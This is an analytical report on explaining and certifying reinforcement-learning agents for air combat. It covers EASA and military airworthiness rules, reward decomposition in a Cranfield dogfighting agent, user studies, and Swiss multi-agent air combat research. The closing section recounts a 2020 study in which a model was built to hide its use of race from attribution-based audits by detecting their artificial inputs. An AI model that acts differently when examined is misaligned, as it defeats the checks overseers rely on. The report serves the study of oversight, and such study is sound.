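For the first group, the developer must list who needs explanations, what each of them needs, and which methods will provide it. The explanations should at least clarify the link between inputs and outputs, and help find remaining bias and check for unintended behaviour. Most of EASA's example methods, which it calls illustrative, are for networks that process images. These include maps of the pixels that influenced an output.

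*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA sets objectives for concepts such as the operational design domain, but that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them. Reinforcement learning is even less settled. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a British case study of an agent that issues heading and altitude changes, lists its explanation methods as "under investigation". The candidates include breaking down the reward, monitoring the agent's estimates of future reward, altering inputs to see how the policy responds, and measuring how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities over the possible actions, as a sign of uncertainty. That last measure would need checking in unfamiliar situations, where a network can give a high probability to the wrong action.

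EASA wants the system to indicate its confidence in its outputs. The system should also monitor whether its inputs are inside the declared domain and its outputs are within expected performance limits. If it detects unsafe operating conditions, the user should find out in time to act.

These warnings are probably more useful to a pilot than a long account of a network's reasoning. In combat, though, the enemy influences the conditions and might use a jammer to push the wingman's inputs outside the declared domain. An airliner can hand control back to its crew, but an uncrewed aircraft needs a safe fallback behaviour, and an enemy who learns what triggers that behaviour can trigger it repeatedly.

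### Explanations for the crew

EASA's objectives for explanations to users cover content, level of detail, timing and validity. The content should let users judge whether a decision was appropriate. Depending on the case, an explanation might give the system's goal, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, the trade-offs it made, the sources of its data, or the assumptions behind its training. For the wingman, the source could matter as much as the goal. A user who sees "Evading missile" might judge the decision differently depending on whether the aircraft's own sensors detected the missile or the warning came over a data link that the enemy may be jamming.

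EASA's guidance says that an explanation's level of detail should depend on the task and the user's expertise and workload. Explanations should be short in time-critical situations, and users may be able to set the level of detail beforehand. EASA also expects that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while sceptics may want more. This is a doubtful guide to design, because a pilot who trusts the wingman too much would get less of the information that could correct the mistake.

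EASA's guidance generally favours giving short-term tactical information before the action. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew first, because the gear will change how the aircraft performs. The guidance also accepts that explaining in real time may bring no benefit in a time-critical situation. A missile warning is both short-term tactical information and time-critical. The wingman could lose its chance to evade if it waited to explain the turn, so a sensible design would turn at once, display a few words, and keep the details for later. EASA requires that users can request more detail.

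Users can receive part of the explanation before take-off. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn in training about how a system works and later use to interpret its behaviour. A pilot who has flown fifty simulated missions with the wingman may need only one word on a display. The pilot could still misinterpret the behaviour, and some of that knowledge may be out of date if the squadron installs a retrained network.

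The validity objective is the shortest and the most important for this subject. It requires the applicant to ensure that the specified explanation is valid, which is close to a requirement for faithfulness. Directive 3000.09 has no such requirement. The 2024 guidance gives several paragraphs of advice on detail and timing, but no method for showing compliance with the validity objective.

### What the aircraft should record

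EASA requires applicants to provide a means of recording the data needed to explain, after the event, how the system behaved and interacted with the user. Recording should start no later than the system itself and continue for as long as it operates.

EASA distinguishes three uses for the data. Airlines use it to monitor the safety of their operations. The developer uses it to look for deviations across day-to-day operations, such as inputs gradually drifting from the conditions assumed in training. Accident investigators use it to reconstruct a particular event. The first two uses don't require a crash-protected recorder.

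For accident investigation, the record must let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, see when communication between the user and the system deteriorated, and identify unexpected behaviour. This may require recording voices or images of the user's workstation. In an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power. Investigators also need a way to find the memory and tools to convert its data into a form they can analyse.

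Such a record would supply much of what engineers need to rerun the wingman's decision. Besides the exact version of the network, they would need any internal memory it carried from one moment to the next and any random numbers it used. Without those, a rerun might produce a different turn, and the engineers would be unable to explain the difference.

The recovery requirement is hard to apply in combat. A beacon that helps investigators find the memory could also lead the enemy to it, and an air force may prefer to have the data erased automatically. Transmitting the records during flight would avoid this problem, but only while the link works. Commanders may therefore have the weakest evidence when an armed aircraft crashes in hostile territory, which is when they need it most.

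### The state of the rules in late 2026

The concept paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can apply it to individual projects. In *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for certification, EASA asks applicants to show compliance with each applicable objective in its guidance.

EASA's general rules are not yet final. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. That proposal concerns systems that assist people or work with them, so it does not cover Level 3. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses by September 10. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

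On June 3, 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and the consultation ran until August 12 (EASA, 2026). If adopted, these additions would close the most obvious gap for air-combat agents. The blog post on the draft describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system takes over monitoring from a person. An uncrewed fighter that loses contact with its pilot might need something similar. Certifiers would then have to establish that the monitoring system could recognise the mistakes of the system it oversees.

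Industry is writing a companion process standard for developing aeronautical products that use AI and getting them approved. The American engineering body SAE calls it ARP6983, and its European partner EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September that year. It is unclear whether the two bodies have since published a final version. The standard could supply some of the methods that EASA's objectives lack, but it would not by itself oblige a military programme to use them.

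### What military authorities use instead

Under EU law, EASA generally does not regulate military flying, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. States certify their own military aircraft, and in the United States the individual services do this.

The American services draw on MIL-HDBK-516C, a 2014 Pentagon handbook of airworthiness criteria. The criteria cover areas from structures and engines to computer systems, and each has a standard and suggested methods of compliance. Each programme selects and adapts the criteria that suit its aircraft. The handbook has no separate criteria for trained networks, so a learned policy comes under the general software criteria. Those rely heavily on clear requirements and tests against them, so programmes face much the same problem as civil certifiers.

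MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, is more helpful about autonomy. It classifies software by the severity of a possible accident and the software's degree of control, because the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate and can't come from historical data alone. The highest control category is for software that can cause an accident with no planned way for anything else to detect the danger and intervene. If that accident could be catastrophic, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety tests. Catastrophic accidents include those that cause a death or a loss of $10 million or more, so the loss of an expensive uncrewed jet can qualify even if nobody is hurt.

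Analysing a network's code again reveals little about its behaviour. But the standard gives designers a reason to limit the network's control, for example with run-time assurance, in which a simpler, verified monitor overrides the network at a safety limit. It also lets senior officials formally accept the remaining risk. If they do, an air force could field a learned policy that nobody can fully explain.

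European states coordinate through the European Defence Agency, which publishes the European Military Airworthiness Requirements and a handbook of certification criteria derived from the American one. National authorities decide how to apply them. Much of the requirements' structure comes from EASA's civil rules, so EASA's work on AI could influence military certification, though it would not be binding.

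In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority regulates military flying. Def Stan 00-970 covers aircraft design, while Def Stan 00-055 and 00-056 cover safety-related software and safety management. British practice relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A developer can use any relevant evidence, including explanations, to argue that a learned function is safe, but the developer and the regulator must settle how much weight an explanation has as evidence. Like their American and European counterparts, the British standards developed around conventional engineering and offer no established method for certifying a learned combat policy.

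### Do explanations speed certification?

EASA lists help with certification among the purposes of explanation, but treats learning assurance as a prerequisite. It considers explainability "impractical" without confidence that the system performs as intended. Its guidance therefore offers only limited support for the common claim that explainable AI will make aircraft that use machine learning quicker to certify. The claim is also hard to test directly, because few machine-learning systems have gone through certification and nobody has a matched pair of programmes, one with explanations and one without.

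The main difficulty with local explanations is coverage, because each one accounts for only one decision. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous choice in one situation out of 10,000. An engineer who reads explanations of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions has a 90% chance of never seeing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the engineer would need to read about 30,000. That would take 500 hours at a minute each, assuming the engineer recognises the danger when it appears. Random testing would need the same number of samples, but a computer can score many tests automatically.

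A global explanation covers more of the policy's behavior, but it has limited value as proof if it is only approximate. Suppose a simple surrogate agrees with the policy 99.9% of the time, and the policy makes a decision every five seconds. The two will disagree about once every 83 minutes. Most disagreements may be harmless, but a certifier who wants fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours can't assume that all of them are. Using an interpretable model to fly the aircraft avoids this problem because engineers can read the actual rules it follows. Even then, someone must check how the rules interact and whether the sensors supply correct information.

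The case for explanations is stronger when they are used to find faults. Suppose the policy makes the dangerous choice only when the wingman has lost its radar track, and then in one situation out of ten. If an explanation shows that the policy relies heavily on the track, engineers can test that condition directly. They would need about 29 random tests with the track lost, instead of 30,000 across all situations, for a 95% chance of finding the fault. A misleading explanation would waste some of this effort, but it need not make the aircraft less safe if engineers run the targeted tests in addition to the broad ones.

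Explanation methods could shorten a programme indirectly by helping engineers find faults before the formal tests. Engineers then won't have to retrain the network halfway through and start the tests again. In one dogfighting study, researchers found a fault by splitting the agent's reward into its parts. A repaired policy still needs the full set of tests, because the repair may have changed its behaviour in other situations.

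Explanations can also expose a missing requirement. Suppose engineers learn from an explanation that the wingman breaks off whenever it loses its radar track, even for half a second. Nobody may have specified how long it should continue without a track. That limit depends on how well the wingman can predict the target's position, whether the crewed fighter can supply a track, and how much danger the pilot would face if the wingman left. Once the engineers and pilots agree on a limit, they can make it a requirement and test the wingman against it.

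## Explaining a dogfighting agent by splitting its reward

Researchers at Cranfield University in England have used an explanation technique called reward decomposition to look for faults in a simulated dogfighter. Designers of a learning agent normally add up everything they want from it into one reward, so its Q-values show how good an action looks overall but not in what respect. Reward decomposition keeps the parts of the reward separate during training. An engineer can then see, for example, that an agent turned left because the turn was likely to put it behind its opponent, even though it would end up further away.

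Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues presented the idea, with two use cases, in a two-page conference paper, *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023). BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, funded the work. The team hoped that explanations would help with verification and certification, so that such agents could enter service sooner. The same four researchers gave a much fuller account in *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (2024).

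### Two angles and a distance

Two angles and a distance describe most of what matters in a dogfight between two aircraft. The line of sight (LOS) is the line from your aircraft to the enemy, and its length is the distance.

The antenna train angle (ATA) is the angle between the direction you are flying and the line of sight to the enemy. It is 0° when you point straight at the enemy and 180° when you fly directly away. The aspect angle (AA) is the angle between the line of sight, extended beyond the enemy, and the direction the enemy is flying. It is 0° when the enemy flies directly away from you and 180° when it points straight at you. If both angles are close to zero, you are behind the enemy and pointing at it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) describes this as the position from which an aircraft can shoot. If both are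 close to 180°, the enemy is behind you and pointing at you.

The Cranfield reward has one part for each of these quantities:

$$r = 0.4\,r_{\text{ATA}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{AA}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{LOS}}$$

The first part of the reward is for pointing at the enemy, and the second is for being behind it. The third is for keeping a distance at which the agent could fire without risking damage to itself, with values from the AlphaDogfight Trials. Saldiran and colleagues deliberately kept the parts simple. A reward that mixed angle and distance might also train a good agent, but a high value would be harder to interpret.

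The simulated aircraft fly in two dimensions at 100 to 250 metres per second. At each step the agent can speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and turn left, turn right or go straight, which makes nine possible actions. It can command changes of up to 10 metres per second in speed and 20 degrees in heading. The agent receives only relative measurements, such as the angles and the distance, because the team wanted to approximate what a pilot can perceive.

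The team had previously worked in three dimensions, where they made an agent fight a copy of itself from a symmetrical start. Neither copy should have had a consistent advantage, but each did better than the other in some regions. They moved to two dimensions to find out why.

### One network for each part

The Cranfield agent has three neural networks, one for each part of the reward. Each estimates a Q-value for every action, counting only its own part. The agent adds the three estimates and takes the action with the highest total:

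$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\text{ATA}}(s,a)+Q_{\text{AA}}(s,a)+Q_{\text{LOS}}(s,a),\qquad \pi(s)=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $\arg\max_a$ means the action $a$ that gives the largest value. The separate estimates are part of the policy, because changing one of them can change what the aircraft does. There is therefore more reason to consider them faithful than there is for a surrogate.

The parts will also be misleading if the training method is wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) identifies a basic flaw in an earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, which trains each part as if it alone will choose all later actions. In a dogfight, the distance network would estimate future reward as if the aircraft will do nothing but adjust its distance, and the pointing network as if it will do nothing but point. No aircraft could follow both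 courses at once, so the sum of the two estimates would be too high.

The researchers showed the effect in a small grid world containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. An agent trained by the earlier method stopped directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. Its separate Q-values explained why. Taking the treasure ended the game, and the gold network estimated that the agent could still collect gold if it kept playing. The treasure network estimated that the agent could still collect the treasure later. The agent therefore kept putting off the treasure, but it never went to collect the gold.

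Their correction makes every part assume the same future, in which the agent takes the action with the best total:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})-Q_c(s,a)\right],\qquad a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{k}Q_k(s',a')$$

This is the ordinary Q-learning rule, except that each part $c$ learns from its own reward $r_c$, while all parts use the same next action $a^{+}$. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the separate values converge to the correct ones if the agent stores them in a table and tries every action in every state often enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. In the grid world, the team could calculate the true values and confirm that their networks came close, but nobody can calculate them exactly for a dogfight with continuous angles and speeds.

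The Cranfield agent also chooses actions based on the summed values. Its training uses double Q-learning, a common refinement in which one set of networks picks the next action and a slower-changing copy estimates that action's value. This reduces Q-learning's tendency to overestimate action values.

### Turning numbers into a sentence

Suppose an agent is behind an enemy and slightly to its left. It can slow down and turn right, or speed up and turn right. Its three networks give these invented estimates:

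| Part of the reward | Slow down, turn right | Speed up, turn right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing at the enemy (ATA) | 21.0 | 20.6 | +0.4 |
| Being behind the enemy (AA) | 15.5 | 13.0 | +2.5 |
| Good distance (LOS) | 6.0 | 7.1 | −1.1 |
| Total | 42.5 | 40.7 | +1.8 |

The agent slows down because the total is higher by 1.8. The last column explains the preference. Slowing down has a clear advantage in staying behind the enemy and a slight one in pointing, and these outweigh a disadvantage in distance. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this column a reward difference explanation. For each part $c$ and two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, it is

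$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Three differences are easy to read, but some agents' rewards have more than ten parts, so the same paper defines a minimal sufficient explanation. The method first adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which total 1.1 here. It then takes the advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds that total. Staying behind the enemy is worth 2.5, which is enough alone, so the explanation can omit pointing. Finally, the method includes the main disadvantages that made those advantages necessary, here distance.

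A program could turn the result into a sentence that a pilot could read, such as "Slowing to stay behind the enemy; closing will take longer." A person would have to write the wording in advance, because the networks produce only numbers, and "stay behind" is the designers' name for one of them.

Saldiran and colleagues instead compare the parts of a single action's expected reward with one another. In one snapshot, the enemy is in front of the agent and within firing range, and the agent slows down and turns right. They explain that the expected reward was higher for pointing and for being behind the enemy than for distance. This doesn't show why the agent chose this action over the other eight. In the invented example, the parts are in the same order for both actions, so the same explanation would fit either choice. Distance also has only half the weight of each angle, so its part will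 tend to be smallest whatever the agent does.

In the snapshot, all nine actions had similar estimated Q-values, even speeding up and turning right, which the researchers thought would put the agent in front of its enemy. One likely reason is that a single action lasts only a moment. Q-values are calculated on the assumption that the agent follows its policy afterwards, so it can often undo a poor move with little loss.

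The explanation is fragile when the totals are nearly equal. In the example, suppose the network estimates the value of being behind the enemy after slowing down at 15.5, but the true value is 13.5. Speeding up would then be the better action, and the advantage given as the main reason for slowing down would be 0.5, not 2.5. An error of about 15% in one estimate would have led the agent to choose the wrong action, with an explanation that made the choice look convincing.

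Engineers could check for such errors by starting many simulated fights from the same position, letting the agent fly, and adding up the rewards it collects for each part. Simulation is the most direct way to find out whether the estimates can be trusted, although the Cranfield team presents avoiding extensive simulation as an advantage of its method.

### From single decisions to regions of the fight

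Saldiran and colleagues found that the separate values could change suddenly, which made them hard to follow during a fight. They therefore extended the method from single decisions to whole regions of the dogfight. Saulières lists this as a global use of reward decomposition.

The team divided the possible positions into four regions. The angles here ignore left and right:

| Region | ATA | AA |
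|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 45° or less | 135° or more |
| Offensive | 90° or less, unless head-on | Any |
| Neutral | More than 90° | Less than 90° |
| Defensive | More than 90° | More than 90° |

They also split each region by whether the angles open to the left or the right, to compare mirror images. The definition of the offensive region is broad enough to include a position that most pilots would want to leave quickly, in which the enemy points straight at the agent while the agent points 80 degrees away from the enemy.

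Within each region, the method calculates each part's share of the total for the action the agent would choose:

$$\text{share}_c(s)=\frac{Q_c(s,\pi(s))}{\sum_k Q_k(s,\pi(s))}$$

It averages these shares over the region and labels as dominant the part whose average is largest in absolute value. In the invented example, pointing has 49% of the total, being behind the enemy has 36%, and distance has 14%. Pointing would therefore be the dominant reward in a region full of such positions, even though it hardly affected the choice.

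The main weakness of the regional explanations is that they do not show which rewards drive the agent's choices. A large share means that the agent expects a lot of that reward, but the agent may expect just as much of it from every action. To find out what drives its choices, engineers would need to average the differences in each expected reward between the chosen action and its alternatives.

Shares are also awkward when the parts have opposite signs. If one part is +10 and another is −9, the total is 1 and the shares are 1,000% and −900%. Ignoring the minus sign still identifies a dominant part, but the figures can no longer be read as percentages of a whole.

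The colour maps let an engineer spot changes that a regional average would hide. Red stands for pointing, green for being behind the enemy and blue for distance. The program divides all three values by the largest and uses the results as the colour strengths. The invented example would give full red, 74% green and 29% blue, which is orange. Plotting the two angles against each other at a fixed distance produces a map of the whole fight.

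The maps can't show more than three parts of the reward. They also don't show how large the values are. If the agent expects equal rewards of all three kinds, the map is white, whether those rewards are all high or all close to zero, so an engineer can't tell a winning position from a losing one by its colour.

### What the maps exposed

At a distance of 2,000 metres, in the first of four groups of positions, pointing at the enemy was dominant in the head-on, offensive and defensive regions, and being behind the enemy was dominant in the neutral region. Saldiran and colleagues found the defensive result suspicious because they thought a human operator would emphasise getting behind the attacker more than pointing at it. It is reasonable to ask a pilot about this, but the shares alone can't show that the agent's tactics were wrong.

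The comparison of mirror images is stronger evidence. Swapping left and right does not change the physics of this simulator, so a sound agent should value both versions equally, but the Cranfield agent did not. Even where the same part of the reward was dominant on both sides, the shares differed. In the maps for 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 metres, the mismatch shrank as the aircraft got closer.

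The researchers suggest that random starting positions left the training unbalanced. Distance may also have contributed, because the training fights began with offsets of no more than 1,000 metres, so the agent probably had less practice at 2,000 metres, where the maps disagreed most.

Two simulated flights showed that the mismatch affected the agent's behaviour. In the first, the aircraft began 1,000 metres apart, with the agent pointing well away from an enemy that flew straight. The agent turned sharply left, lined up with the enemy, sped up and closed in. Pointing had the largest share during the turn, and the share for distance grew during the chase, as one would hope.

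The second flight was the mirror image of the first. The agent turned sharply right but then failed to close the distance to the enemy. After 20 seconds, slowing down had the highest total, mainly because of the estimated reward for being behind the enemy. The distance network gave its highest value to speeding up and turning left. Slowing down so far from the enemy made little sense, and the researchers concluded that the policy had a fault.

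They overstate the case when they add that this kind of investigation would have been impossible without reward decomposition. An engineer could have seen from the flight paths that one agent closed in while its mirror image did not, and the total Q-values would have shown that slowing down scored highest. The decomposition also showed that one particular estimate was mostly responsible. This helps in repairing the agent because it suggests where to look first. But a disagreement between two parts doesn't by itself indicate a fault, since any agent with several aims has to trade them off.

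In a third simulation, the same agent flew both aircraft. The agent had trained only against an opponent that moved at random. The two aircraft began in equally good positions, but one kept the initiative better. The fight ended after 55 seconds in a turning contest that neither could win.

Engineers can prevent left–right faults without explaining the agent's behaviour. When the enemy is on the left, they can mirror the situation before passing it to the agent, then mirror the action it chooses. The agent would then treat both sides identically. It could still slow down when it should close in, but it would do so on both sides.

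Juozapaitis and colleagues found a different kind of fault in a simulated moon lander. Its designers had guided the agent's learning with small rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The separate values showed that these guiding rewards controlled almost every decision, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. The agent landed safely anyway, so tests of its landings would not have revealed the problem.

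The Cranfield reward consists entirely of such guidance, with no part for hitting the enemy or being hit. Explanations built from the networks therefore cannot show that the agent turned to avoid being shot down, however accurate the networks become.

### How far this is from a combat aircraft

A two-dimensional simulator leaves out much of real dogfighting, including how pilots trade height for speed and back. An aircraft that is badly placed for the next ten seconds may still have enough energy to win afterwards. Designers could add a reward for energy and train a fourth network for it. The explanations would then have to cover this reward too, and the three-colour maps could not show it.

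The restriction to nine actions is harder to remove. The method needs a Q-value for every action, so that the agent can pick the best and an engineer can compare it with the rest. The agent that Dantas and colleagues built chooses any heading and airspeed within a continuous range, so no chart could include every alternative. Engineers could compare the chosen heading with a few others, but they would have to decide which ones. Researchers in computer networking have trained a separate model to predict the parts of future reward for an existing controller, even one with continuous actions. Such a model explains the controller post hoc, and somebody must check that its predictions match the controller's results.

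The reward must also divide into parts that mean something by themselves. The main term of the Brazilian reward does. It uses the same two angles as the Cranfield reward, and for each pair of aircraft it equals

$$1-\frac{\text{ATA}}{180^{\circ}}-\frac{\text{AA}}{180^{\circ}}$$

An engineer could give each angle its own network. The Brazilian speed term is harder to split this way because it multiplies the advantage in angle by the difference in airspeed. A low value could reflect a poor expected angle, too little expected speed or both.

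Even a perfect set of bars would be hard to use in a cockpit, because the values change quickly and a pilot can't study a chart while fighting. The Cranfield examples all involve an engineer who can pause a recording and take time to study the chart. BAE Systems' *Could we create an AI-driven tactics engine for use within synthetic training* (2025) describes a different approach, for a tactics program whose behaviour in simulated training had to be understandable to instructors. It combines deep learning with decision trees, which describe the manoeuvres.

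### Do the bars help people?

Saldiran and colleagues report no test with pilots, and their remarks about what a human operator would expect are their own judgments. The best evidence that people can use reward decomposition comes from much simpler settings.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber et al., 2022) reports two online experiments with members of the public, one using a simulated motorway (127 participants after screening) and one using the video game Ms. Pac-Man (159 participants). Participants had to work out what different agents prioritised, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. Some watched short videos of the agent, while others saw still images with bars showing the separate Q-values.

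The bars improved people's answers in both experiments. When an agent's priorities were close together, showing its most important moments rather than typical ones seemed to help further. For example, one car received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants ranked its preferences correctly 18% of the time when they watched videos of typical moments, 44% when they saw bars for typical moments, and 55% when they saw bars for the most important moments. Guessing among the three possible answers would be correct 33% of the time.

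These results deserve some caution. The researchers worked out the correct answers for the Ms. Pac-Man agents partly from the agents' Q-values, and participants who saw the bars were given the same kind of evidence. The agents also learned with the hybrid reward architecture, whose separate values may not match what the agent later does, so participants might have read the bars correctly and still misunderstood the agent.

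The task also differed from a pilot's. Participants ranked an agent's general preferences without the time pressure of a fight, whereas a pilot needs to predict its next manoeuvre. Knowing that a wingman usually values pointing above distance might help with that, but the experiments did not test whether it does.

People who saw the bars gave better answers than people who watched videos, but were no more confident or satisfied. An air force that used pilots' satisfaction ratings to choose between two displays might therefore see no difference between one that helped and one that didn't.

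### Does a score explain a choice?

Kar and colleagues (2025) explain a simulated fighter's choices more simply, by comparing the reward of the action it took with the rewards of actions it could have taken but didn't, which they call counterfactual actions. The fighter has to reach a target and either engage or evade an enemy on the way, and it succeeded in 82.5% of 1,000 episodes.

The success rate measures how well the agent performs its task. It is not evidence that the explanations are sound, because an agent that failed every time could be explained with an equally detailed table.

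Suppose the table gives 8 points for turning left, 5 for flying straight and 2 for turning right. An engineer can then say that the agent turned left because turning left scored highest. Since the agent was trained to seek high scores, this means little more than that it did what it was trained to do. The table doesn't show why the left turn scored higher, so the engineer can't use it to predict what the agent would do if the enemy were slightly further away.

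Such a table is more useful when the chosen action did not have the highest immediate reward. The agent may have accepted a worse position now for a better one later, or it may have made a mistake. Immediate rewards alone can't distinguish these cases. Q-values include later rewards, but they are the agent's own estimates and might contain the same mistake.

Splitting the score improves on this. "It slowed down to stay behind the enemy, although that meant closing more slowly" explains, in terms of the agent's aims, why it preferred one action to another. The explanation could have been different, and engineers can check it against simulated flights. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) argues for comparing the bars of two actions in this way, and notes that a person may also want to know which inputs produced a particular bar.

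Some critics consider explanations based on values inherently problematic. Saldiran and colleagues reply that such explanations can still expose misbehaviour. This is a good defence of using them in the laboratory, where an engineer who finds a strange preference can investigate it further, but a commander at an inquiry may have no other evidence. Milani and colleagues also think reward-based explanations need further steps before anyone can act on them.

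Engineers can also trace each estimate back to the agent's inputs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines reward decomposition with an analysis of flight paths and with saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that most affect an output. Shapley values, which divide an output among its inputs, could serve the same purpose. For the Cranfield agent that slowed down, engineers could vary the distance while keeping the angles fixed, and watch the estimate for being behind the enemy. If slowing down lost its advantage once the enemy was within 1,000 metres, a lack of practice at long range would become a much more likely cause. They could then test this by retraining the agent with more distant starts.

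## Explaining agents that fight as a team: the Swiss multi-aircraft studies

The Cranfield dogfighter flies alone, so explaining its behaviour means explaining one aircraft's choices. In a team, an aircraft may turn because of something a teammate did, and it can be hard to trace a win or a loss to any one aircraft. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) reviews explanation methods for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in the same environment, and adapts various methods to simulated air combat. The researchers see uses for the work in strategic planning and in training military personnel.

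The research comes from the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Lugano and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. SUPSI, a Swiss university that helps run the institute, describes a long collaboration with the Swiss defence department. How well any method can explain the group's agents depends on how the group built them. Two of its other papers describe this in detail.

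### Two layers of decisions

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) simulates close fights in two dimensions, with two types of aircraft on each team. One type is faster, turns more quickly and carries rockets. The other has no rockets, but its cannon reaches 4.5 kilometres, compared with 2 for the first type. The simulation has no radar, and the information the agents receive is always correct.

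Each type of aircraft has two lower policies, one for fighting and one for escaping. An upper policy chooses between them. The researchers call it the commander, although it is a neural network and decides separately for each aircraft.

| Policy | What it receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | The aircraft's position, speed and heading; its two nearest opponents and two nearest teammates | Whether to escape, or which of the two opponents to attack |
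| Fight | The aircraft's own state and ammunition; one opponent; the nearest teammate | Heading, speed, cannon and rockets |
| Escape | The aircraft's own state and ammunition; two opponents; the nearest teammate | The same as the fight policy |

A choice by the upper policy lasts up to ten simulation steps. It ends early if an aircraft is lost, one of the team's own aircraft nears the edge of the map, or either side gets into a good firing position.

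The best version won 63.7% of 1,000 three-against-three fights and lost 16.2%, with the rest drawn. Its opponents were fairly simple, switching between fighting and fleeing at random. When the upper policy could only order an attack on the nearest opponent, the win rate fell to 53.5%. A version that received data on three opponents instead of two won only 48.2%.

A follow-up, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), moved to three dimensions and a realistic flight model. The aircraft are F-16s and A-4 Skyhawks, armed only with cannon. Of the three lower policies, "engage" manoeuvres behind an enemy, "attack" tries to destroy it, and "defend" keeps away from it. Each type of aircraft has its own upper policy, which picks one of the three.

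### What the choice of mode explains

The two layers give engineers a readable record of which mode each aircraft was in. If a wingman turned away from its target, they could see at once whether the upper policy had selected an escape. According to the three-dimensional study, its hierarchy supports "structured and explainable reasoning", and the record at least narrows the search for a cause to one network.

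But a mode's name only describes what the designers hoped the network would learn. In some fights in the two-dimensional study, the researchers saw aircraft flee under the fight policy, for example when their team outnumbered its opponents. The researchers suggest that the agents had too little practice in lopsided fights. A cockpit display based on the mode would have shown "attacking" while the aircraft fled. The escape policy can also shoot, although it receives no reward for a kill.

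Even the designers' description of a reward can be misleading. Selmonaj and colleagues say that the reward for a kill encourages efficient use of ammunition, but their printed formula gives more credit when the aircraft has used more ammunition. If the code matches the formula, an explanation such as "it held its fire to save ammunition" would describe the opposite of the actual incentive.

The record also doesn't show why the upper policy chose a mode or a target. It usually picked the nearest opponent but fairly often picked the second nearest. The researchers found this variation hard to explain because it depends on the particular fight and on what the lower policies did between the upper policy's choices.

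### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution tries to answer the "why" question by giving each input a share of the credit for an output. A popular version uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the network's inputs, and the winnings are its score for an action. The share of input $i$, out of a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, is

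$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when the network has only the inputs in the set $S$. The bracket is the change in score from adding input $i$. The fraction weights these changes so that $\phi_i$ is the average change over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

Suppose an agent's score for "fire" depends on the range to the enemy and the angle to it. The score is 0.2 with neither input, 0.5 with range alone, 0.3 with angle alone, and 0.9 with both. Range adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after angle, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Angle adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, which is the rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

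Shapley values can hide how the inputs work together. Consider another agent that scores 0.2 with neither input, 0.65 with range alone, 0.45 with angle alone and 0.9 with both. Its Shapley values are the same as the original agent's, 0.45 for range and 0.25 for angle. If both agents fire at scores above 0.6, this one would fire on range alone, while the original also needs a suitable angle. An engineer who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell which agent would fire on range alone.

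A network needs a number in every input slot, so it is also unclear what running it "without" an input means. Programs usually fill the slot with an average or with values from other situations, and the choice affects the answer. In the Swiss agents, the fight policy of the rocket-carrying type has 27 inputs, which form about 134 million possible subsets, so engineers would have to estimate the Shapley values from a sample. The distance to the opponent appears twice among those inputs, and the positions of the two aircraft imply it a third time. Shapley values would divide the credit for distance among these copies, so each might look unimportant.

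Replacing only one copy also creates an impossible situation, in which the enemy is both two and ten kilometres away. The network never trained on such inputs, so its response to them is weak evidence of how it flies. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building a program that judged criminal defendants by race when its input looked like a real record, and by an irrelevant detail when the input looked artificial. Attribution methods work largely by feeding a model artificial inputs, so a Shapley-based method often failed to identify race as the main factor, although race decided every real case.

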